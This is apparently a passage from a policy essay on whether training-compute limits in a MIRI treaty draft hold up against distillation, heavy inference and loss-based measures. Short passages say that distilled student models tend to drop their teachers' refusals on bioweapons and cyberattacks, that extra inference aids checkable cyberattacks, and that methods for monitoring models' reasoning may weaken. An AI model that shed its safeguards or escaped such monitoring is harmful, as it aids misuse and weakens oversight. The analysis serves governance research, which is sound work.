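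Gudibande and colleagues found a similar gap in conversation in an earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the students had copied ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap on tasks the examples did not cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples. Later students did much better, partly because they learned from teachers' written-out reasoning and started from base models with more pretraining.

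Erben and colleagues report that fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% on a test of school arithmetic, using about 2% of the model's original training compute. They also report that small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects, though in one recent result, this improved at around 1.6 billion parameters. A model of that size is tiny by current standards and can be trained on 18 trillion tokens with less than a fifth of the compute the MIRI draft allows.

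Student models may also lack their teachers' safeguards. Anthropic considers models distilled from its own unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a distiller selects useful answers and has little reason to include refusals. A student can therefore be less capable than its teacher but more dangerous if someone wants to misuse it.

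Training compute thus remains a better guide to how much a distilled model knows than to how well it reasons. This is only limited help to a ban aimed at models that could automate AI research, because mathematics and programming are among the skills that distillation transfers best.

### Whose computation counts?

A student model's training compute total includes its own training. The dispute is over whether it should also include the compute used to train the teacher and to run it to produce data.

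Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. They include the compute used to run the teacher only when its output serves one particular student, as probabilities supplied during training do. They treat text that any developer could reuse like any other dataset, and admit that this is in tension with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

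The European Commission's later guidelines (2025) are stricter about text. A developer must count the computation used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a teacher model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The computation used to train the teacher is exempt.

A sample calculation shows when these rules matter. The student has 7 billion parameters and is pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Its teacher, R1, has 37 billion active parameters and took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In one version, R1 writes 16 billion tokens, and the developer keeps 4 billion and trains the student on them twice. In the other, the student learns to match R1's next-token probabilities throughout pretraining. Google trained some of its small Gemma 2 models this way, with a different teacher.

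| Computation counted | Student of R1's text | Student of R1's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 7.6 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| Plus running the teacher | 7.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Plus training the teacher | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 |

For the student trained on the teacher's text, running the teacher adds less than 0.2% to the total compute, so it makes almost no difference whether a regulator follows the study or the guidelines. For the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, the teacher has to process all 18 trillion tokens. Counting that compute raises the total from below the MIRI limit to twice the limit, so a developer who wanted to stay under it would choose to train on text.

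Only the bottom row accounts for the large run behind a student trained on a teacher's text, but adding all of the teacher's training compute has serious drawbacks. If a thousand developers used R1 as a teacher, each would have to count the same 4 × 10^24 operations. A student with 100 million parameters would exceed the limit just as one with 7 billion would, even though it might be able to do very little. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to convert the improvement from a teacher into an equivalent amount of compute.

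Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the gap without this sum. A law could cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, regardless of the student's own training compute. Or it could apply a threshold ten times lower to models that use distillation, to offset the largest compute saving they expect. Either rule would determine which developers must report and test their models, and the burden would be small because few companies train at that scale.

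Both remedies become severe when they are part of a ban. Covering every student of a large teacher would outlaw even the smallest model trained on R1's answers. A tenfold reduction would lower the MIRI limit for distilled models to 10^23 FLOP, which allows fewer than a billion parameters for a model trained on 18 trillion tokens. This would rule out the 7-billion-parameter student, along with many harmless models whose developers had used some synthetic text.

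Rules that ignore small amounts of fine-tuning can miss large gains from distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on DeepMind's scaling law, which predicts that 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, about the smallest improvement that is clearly more than chance. But that calculation applies to more training on the same kind of text. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter student on R1's solutions took about 0.04% of its pretraining compute and greatly improved its performance in mathematics. Erben and colleagues' proposal to omit operations below 20% of the total from detailed reports has the same weakness, although they would let regulators ask for the details when a technique seems risky.

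Any rule that considers more than the student model's own training also has to work when developers are dishonest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether someone used distillation or fine-tuning to stay under a threshold. Even an inspector with access to the training data may be unable to tell which model wrote a text, or whether a model wrote it.

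### Would a ban leave students without teachers?

Defenders of a ban can answer that distillation only spreads abilities that some large run has already produced, so a ban on training more capable models would leave none to distil. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this argument for a slowdown in the United States alone, since Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to copy. If distillation is the core of those companies' strategy, as the American agencies say, a halt at the frontier would slow them considerably even if they never joined it.

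The argument works only for teachers that do not exist yet. DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI estimates was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B are both above the MIRI limit, and both have open weights. Anthropic's defences do not help here, because anyone with enough hardware can run these models as teachers without an account that a company could close, and can read their full reasoning and exact probabilities.

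The MIRI draft would barely restrict fine-tuning small models on R1's solutions. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on them takes 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the 10^22 at which oversight begins. At the speed the drafters assume, 16 H100s would finish in about six hours. A developer could use the same examples to fine-tune a model with as many as 200 billion active parameters without having to report it. Pretraining a new student model with nearly 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse data from a forbidden teacher model, but the draft does not tell them to.

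How much distillation harms the treaty depends on the treaty's purpose. MIRI does not consider existing models dangerous in the relevant sense, so a student that only matches R1 is no step towards superintelligence. Anyone who can download the student could also have downloaded R1. Distillation makes R1's abilities available on cheaper hardware, which matters for misuse and for how many copies someone can run in secret, but it does not raise the highest level of ability.

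The date of the treaty matters more, because each stronger open-weight model released before it takes effect cannot be recalled and will remain available to distill from. Closed models would also remain available, because the draft allows companies to keep running them. People have already tried to distill the best of these. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only misuse case in its latest review that involved its most powerful class of models, Fable and Mythos, was an attempt at distillation. A treaty could require companies to defend closed models against such attempts.

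### Can a student surpass its teacher?

The reply that distilled models still need a large teacher would fail if a series of small runs could surpass the best existing model. Imitation alone cannot be relied on to achieve this, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's mistakes as well as its strengths. None of the six models distilled from R1 beat it on AIME or GPQA Diamond.

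A student can learn from better work than its teacher usually produces if the developer can recognise correct solutions and trains the student only on those. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of producing at least one correct solution. The school arithmetic experiment that Erben and colleagues cite used data from GPT-3.5, which scored 77.4%. The researchers added a second small model to choose among the student's answers, and the pair reached 81.5%. Much of that advantage came from making several attempts at each question, so only part of it is a gain from training.

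A student model can also start by learning from the teacher and then learn from its own successes. In an experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, an agent that learned from several specialist teachers matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and eventually outperformed it by 42%. For a related technique, they report that reusing an earlier agent cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match that agent, but only 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it. These were reinforcement-learning agents, so the numbers may not apply to large language models. It makes sense that the savings shrink, though, because the student can learn less from the teacher once it has caught up.

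A saving of 2 to 5 times would still weaken a treaty somewhat. It equals between eight months and a year and a half of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, and developers could have it on the day the treaty began. To save more, they would have to repeat the process, using each student model as the next teacher. This is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and much less so where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

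Repeated improvement, like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, takes a lot of computation to generate and check attempts, even if training each student takes little. Erben and colleagues would count that computation when the attempts depend on the state of the model in training. Under their rule, a developer who instead saved the successful attempts as a reusable dataset could exclude the computation used to generate them. The Commission's rule would require the developer to include it unless the dataset was public.

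## Can computing power spent after training make up for a small training run?

A developer barred from training a larger model can still run a small one for longer, and the MIRI draft does not limit this. If enough inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as capable as one trained with 10^26, the draft would permit capabilities it is meant to prevent.

Computing power spent after training makes a very large difference in the game of Go. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), an essay from the University of Oxford, gives two ratings for the final version of AlphaGo Zero. The network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it picked its moves without looking ahead, and 5,185, far above any human, when it searched through possible continuations before each move. (A lead of 400 points on this scale means winning about ten games in eleven.) But Go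 has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can always find out whether a line of play worked, whereas most other work offers no such test.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps that let it break a problem into parts, detect mistakes and try again, but the extra tokens take more computation.

The gains from spending more compute after training eventually run out. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, point out that models can take in only a limited amount of text and have trouble using all of it when it is very long. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project that Barnett mentored, compared models' scores on four benchmarks with the number of tokens they wrote. For models from every half-year in the data, scores rose and then levelled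 off. In most of those periods, the run with the most tokens did not get the highest score. However, newer models can use more tokens before their scores stop rising.

A model can also spend tokens on criticising and revising a finished answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the gain from this as:

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × d

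Here p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time, corrects 20% of its wrong answers and turns 5% of its right answers wrong gains nothing from revision. In the experiments, revision changed average scores in mathematics and programming by less than one percentage point.

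### Many attempts and the need for a checker

Instead of thinking longer, a model can try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. If its success rate is 0.01%, it needs 10,000 attempts to reach 63%, and if the rate is zero, more attempts don't help.

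*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the effect of giving Llama 3 8B, which the MIRI limit would permit, many attempts at each problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model found a right answer at least once for 82.9% of them with 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000.

These figures describe what a user could get with a perfect checker. Without one, the user has to choose among 10,000 answers, and a random choice is right with probability p, however large k is. Taking the most common answer works better only if that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over thousands of attempts will then almost always be wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this effect to explain why the accuracy of voting levels off while the chance of producing at least one right answer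 keeps rising. In the Llama experiment, both voting and models trained to score answers stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

An imperfect checker also sets a ceiling. Suppose that it passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and that the model keeps trying until something passes. The answer that passes is right with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a test passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, a model that is right on 30% of its attempts will be right in 90% of the answers that pass, but a model that is right on 1% will be right in only 17%. More attempts do not change either figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models do even worse, because their wrong programs pass incomplete tests more often. They concluded that, with such tests, no amount of resampling lets a weak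 model match a sufficiently strong one. When a wrong answer did some harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between weak models and false passes on three sets of programming problems.

Yang and colleagues show how much it matters how a model's final answer is chosen from several attempts. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 tasks, and at least one program was right in 457 of the 500 cases. When each model judged its own programs, it submitted a right one in only 376 cases, and it often missed because it failed to return a usable choice. Picking the program that passed the most of the task's sample tests produced a right submission in 453 cases.

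Checking each step helps even more than checking finished work. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If it can check each step and try it up to ten times before going on, it succeeds 98% of the time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) lists tests, proof checking and type information as possible sources of such checks, so the checker need not be a stronger model.

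### Many agents at once

Agents are models that act, for example by running commands or using apps. A thousand agents can do a thousand separate jobs, or share a large job if somebody can divide it. Adding agents increases how much work gets done more reliably than how hard that work can be, because a job that no copy of the model can do remains undone.

Agents also have trouble with repeated attempts. A model can discard a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but an agent that deletes a file or sends a message changes the situation for its next attempt. Yang and colleagues therefore had models draft several plans, choose one and carry it out once. On 160 tasks involving everyday apps, this lowered the average success rate by four to five percentage points. The result is weak evidence about planning itself, because two of the five models usually failed before carrying out any plan. Developers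 can keep one attempt from affecting the next by letting agents practise on copies of the environment, which are easy to make for software but hard to make for a laboratory or a company.

### What inference can replace

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI proposed a rule of thumb that each technique they studied can cut training compute by a factor of about ten but requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats this rule. *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, also from Epoch AI, adds that the tradeoff works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Ord turns these findings into a formula in which each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to a fivefold increase in pretraining, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

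Ruiloba Portilla tested the exchange on newer models, using the science questions of GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP generated 111,300 tokens over the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 generated 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the two token counts give a ratio of only 14. The difference in FLOP is smaller. If the larger models have about three times as many parameters, each of their tokens takes about three times as much compute, so the smaller models need only five to eight times the inference compute.

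He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with less compute than the MIRI limit (gpt-oss-20b, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP) and one with more (gpt-oss-120b, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The larger model scored higher at every amount of inference. It also gained five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service conversations. In general, extra tokens helped the larger model more on harder benchmarks. This fits the mathematical analysis in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which found that extra compute helps more in inference than in training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

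*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a second model, a verifier, to score the steps or the finished solutions that a small model wrote. With this help, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 75.6% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, while Llama 3.1 405B, answering once, solved 71.4%. The large model took 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 225 times the 1.6 × 10^23 used for the small one. The small model also did better on the harder AIME 2024 competition, but only by nine problems to seven out of 30.

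The comparison is less impressive given that the large model had no search or verifier of its own, and that the FLOP totals leave out the training of the verifiers, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Scher estimates that training the general Qwen model of that size took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the best available verifier may itself come from a run that the MIRI draft would forbid.

Liu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model is legal under the MIRI limit, and with search it scored 83.3% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. They put R1's training compute at 79 times the smaller model's, but they seem to have counted all of R1's parameters instead of only the active ones. Counting only the active ones gives a ratio of about four.

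| Comparison | Task | Extra inference | Training compute replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson's rule | Several | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Ord's formula | General rule | 10 times | 5 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions, score of 70% | 14 to 25 times the tokens | 10 times |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B model | Competition mathematics | Search with a verifier | 225 times, against a model answering once |
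| Liu and colleagues, R1 student | Competition mathematics | Search with a verifier | About 4 times |

No fixed amount of computing power after training makes up for a given shortfall in training, because the best method depends on the model and the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found no method that was always best. For tasks involving images, *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that extra inference helped small models the most but made them worse at tasks that only require seeing what is in the image.

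### Can 10^24 FLOP match 10^26?

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that an ability requiring 10^26 training FLOP may require only 10^24 with repeated sampling or deeper reasoning, but gives no measurements to support these numbers. Ord gives a similar example, in which 10,000 times as much inference raises a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^27.

By Ord's formula, a model trained with one-hundredth of the compute needs about 720 times as much inference compute to match the larger model. Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 25 times more inference for each factor of ten in training gives about 630 times, and his token counts give about 200 times. But he observed only one tenfold step, on one test, and two steps may reach the plateau. The larger model can also reason at length, and in his data the models with more training compute performed better at any given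 number of tokens.

Yang and colleagues gave inexpensive models up to four times their usual budget and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, a current frontier model, which answered each task once. The table shows the best result any inexpensive model achieved with any method.

| Task | Best inexpensive model | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Programming | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 (99 with a missing library installed) |
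| App workflows | 82 of 160 | 148 of 160 |
| Terminal tasks | 3 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

In programming, the best inexpensive model already scored 99 without extra inference. In mathematics, it got 52 problems right at a cost of $0.18 per problem at the provider's peak price, or about half that off-peak, while Opus got 57 right at $0.10 per problem. A budget four times the usual is far too small to test a claim about budgets hundreds of times the usual, and the study compares prices instead of training compute. Still, the inexpensive models were furthest behind on long tasks with many actions, which resemble AI research or a cyberattack more than a mathematics problem does.

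The claim therefore holds for some competition mathematics, if the larger model has to answer without search. Nobody has shown it for general ability. A tenfold saving is much better supported than a hundredfold one, and even a tenfold saving matters to a treaty. In the earlier illustration, it raised the probability that the MIRI limit fails from 1/6 to 1/3.

Developers could also design models to make many attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates how to divide a training budget between model size and training data for such use. The best choice is a small model trained on far more text than usual, because each attempt then takes less computing power. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 24 trillion tokens.

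### Ord's argument and his repair

Ord concludes in his original essay that inference scaling could make the whole approach of training thresholds unworkable. He worries most about someone using perhaps 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important tasks. He acknowledges that the main limitation is that many methods reach a plateau, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to use most of that computation. But he expects the plateaus to occur at higher levels of computation, since OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the smaller o1-mini.

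Ord (2025) takes a milder position in his revised version later that year, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He says inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but regulators need not abandon them, because the most capable models will probably still be those with large amounts of training compute.

Ord thinks adding inference to the FLOP total would not solve the problem, because the total would then depend on how each person uses the model. He suggests a lower threshold for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. A law could cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and also reasoning models above 10^24. He concedes that this makes the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

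A lower threshold of this kind suits a law that requires testing better than it suits a ban. In the MIRI draft, it would be 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the current limit. But a developer could release an ordinary model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP, and somebody else could then train it to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason with roughly 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount at which the draft's oversight begins. The lower threshold would therefore have to cover every model that someone could train to reason, which includes most sizeable language models.

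A treaty could instead keep one limit and set it low enough to leave a margin for inference. Part of that margin already exists, because MIRI judged the models of 2025 as people used them, and many of those models reasoned at length. Drafters would only need to allow for inference beyond what testers have tried.

### Inference in existing law

Ansari compares the European Union's AI Act, the revoked American executive order of 2023 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none imposes duties based on inference compute. The threshold in California's law, which he leaves out, also counts only the computation used to make or modify a model. A company can therefore use a thousand times as much inference compute to run its service without crossing any of these thresholds.

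European law does address inference indirectly. Ord notes that the AI Act's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. This affects how they assess models the Act already covers, but it does not extend the Act to a smaller model that is run for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" can cover a model whose abilities come from reasoning, unless regulators interpret it quite broadly. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities.

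Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and companies already sell the underlying technology for fifteen of them. He considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

### Does heavy inference need a large cluster?

Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Some arithmetic shows when this is true.

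This example uses a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters and so needs 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Chips usually run far below their peak speed when they generate text, so the example assumes that an H100 reaches 10% of its peak, or 10^14 operations per second. It also assumes that each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, which is faster than a person reads. The right-hand column assumes 630 times as many tokens for the same work, which might make up for using 100 times less compute in training.

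| Copies' worth of work | H100s with ordinary inference | H100s with 630 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10, to hold the parameters | 23 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 230,000 |

Barnett's reply works when a developer wants to run many copies of a model. A developer who wants a thousand artificial researchers, and uses inference to make up for a small training run, needs a data centre large enough that Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find it easily. Ord makes the same point by noting that if each task takes 100 times the inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

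The reply fails for ordinary inference, shown in the left-hand column. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could run more than 400 copies this way. If a model below the training limit were dangerous with ordinary inference alone, nobody would need a large cluster to use it widely. Inference is also easy to spread out because separate copies don't need fast connections, so 23 clusters of 16 chips could run nearly 10,000 copies.

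A single user with a few tasks does not need a large cluster in either case. Suppose a larger model would finish a task in 10,000 tokens. The smaller one would need 6.3 million for the same task, which would take 16 H100s about five minutes. Those chips could complete nearly 300 such tasks a day, but a million would take nine years. They are therefore too slow for large-scale AI research, but they could provide occasional expert help if the extra inference works for the task.

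Whether extra inference helps depends, again, on how easily the results can be checked. Someone looking for a way to break into a program can run each attempt against a copy of it and see which one succeeds. Without a laboratory, a thousand attempts at designing a pathogen mostly produce a thousand untested designs. Extra inference therefore probably makes small models more useful for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although Ord mentions chemical and biological weapons as cases where high performance on a few tasks might be enough.

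Even when the work needs a large cluster, the treaty's inspectors have to do more than find the cluster, because running existing models stays legal. Barnett says that if dangerous models existed, inspectors would have to detect forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that the chips ran only approved models.

The cluster that heavy inference requires is also likely to shrink. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues on similar grounds that high inference costs may not last. Some of the decline comes from better models, whose development a treaty would slow, but cheaper chips and more efficient software would continue to lower costs.

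A developer might also need to pay for heavy inference only once. If each solution took five minutes, 16 H100s could produce 1,000 in three and a half days, and 1,000 worked solutions were enough for Muennighoff and colleagues to improve their model. Ord describes a cycle in which developers use inference to raise a model's performance, train a new model to match that performance without the extra computation, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Ord thinks the cycle might stall quickly with language models, and as of October 2025 he had not seen a company make it work. If it worked, copies of the new model would have the improved ability at the ordinary cost of inference, and the developer could run hundreds of them on the same 16 chips.

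## Does a model's loss reveal specific dangerous abilities?

Most of the evidence on what small training runs can achieve comes from mathematics, programming and science questions, because the answers are easy to mark. Treaty drafters care about other abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into a power company's network or taking over AI research. Compute can predict those abilities through a model's loss only if the loss contains some information about them. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published losses for their own models, which companies had rarely done, and started an argument about how useful the number is.

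### What an average leaves out

Developers calculate the loss by averaging over every token in a collection of text. If a share w of those tokens concerns one subject, then:

L = w × L(subject) + (1 − w) × L(rest)

Suppose that one token in a million is about growing dangerous viruses, and that a new model has a loss of 1 on those tokens where the old model had 5. The new model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, up from 0.7%, so it has learned a great deal of virology. But this lowers its average loss by only 0.000004, which is too small to detect. OpenAI's average loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so ordinary progress lowered it by the same amount about every hour and a half.

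Measuring loss separately on different kinds of text helps somewhat. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code, instead of one mixed collection. Inspectors could likewise collect text about pathogens and track a model's loss on it. That loss would still measure how well the model predicts sentences about pathogens, not how well it performs a task. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the same distinction for loss in general, although he is struck by how well loss still correlates with how good models seem in use.

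A developer can also remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with little effect on its average loss. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests but far worse on tests of that subject, a difference that a FLOP count doesn't show.

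### Sudden abilities and coarse scoring

The gap between loss and specific abilities became obvious with GPT-3 in 2020. People were impressed that the model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. An older forum comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, argues that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank". Perplexity is calculated from loss, and Penn Treebank is a standard collection of newspaper text.

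*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and larger ones had, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these sudden jumps came from how the tasks were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its scores improved gradually with model size.

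Some arithmetic shows how both descriptions can be true. If an answer has n tokens, all of which must be right, and the model's loss on each of them is L, the chance of a fully correct answer is:

success = e^(−n × L)

| Loss on the answer | Chance of each token | 5-token answer | 20-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 90% | 59% | 12% | Nearly 0% |
| 0.051 | 95% | 77% | 36% | Nearly 0% |
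| 0.010 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

The loss falls steadily, but the ability to write the 200-token answer seems to appear suddenly. A cyberattack needs every part to work, so the column with the sudden jump is closer to what a treaty is meant to address. Mistakes matter less in real tasks when a model can notice and correct them. Forecasting the jump would also require the loss on the answers themselves, which can move quite differently from the average loss over ordinary text.

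Loss is nevertheless a better guide than model size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes. Scores on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Large and small models began to improve at the same loss, and the effect remained under finer scoring. But the researchers identified this threshold from the test scores, and it would be different for a different collection of text.

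Later work has made performance on individual tasks look harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, performance jumped, got worse with scale or followed no clear trend. Forecasters do better if they start from other test scores, as Ruan and colleagues did when they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks. However, that method requires testing a finished model, and a ban has to work before the model exists.

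### OpenAI's case for the loss

OpenAI's chief scientist takes a much more favourable view of loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a program can store a token in −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. The average token takes 1.31 bits at GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, and 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76. A model that compresses text more must have found more of the patterns in it, and Pachocki thinks finding patterns is the main way surprising abilities arise.

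OpenAI published the losses of its base models (models after pretraining only) on a fixed set of code that was not in their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

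Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in which Pachocki turns this into a proposal. Developers would adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross the first until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because he expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as the loss falls. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree, before anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack the arguments for their safety.

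Pachocki treats loss as a measure of general intelligence and doesn't claim that it identifies particular abilities. He says he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for it today. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that his post acknowledges. One is that loss is detached from evaluations that anybody could act on. Another is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, or therefore how much room for improvement is left.

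Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in a reply quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that no one on Earth had predicted where on the scale each ability would fall. The mathematics results, which began at about 0.76, fit his complaint, because a regulator choosing a limit in 2024 would have needed that number in advance.

### Why did the loss start falling faster?

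Two days after the post, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an analysis of OpenAI's 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the data, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one. Thirteen models is a small sample for fitting a trend that changes slope. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the factor between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

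One possible explanation is that a backlog of ordinary improvements arrived together, along with larger runs that OpenAI could by then afford. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not insist that this explanation is true, but thinks others should have to be shown to be better. If it is right, nobody should expect the new rate to last.

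The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, and one of his criticisms is that OpenAI measured the loss on code, while recent models train on more code than older ones did. OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. The company also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

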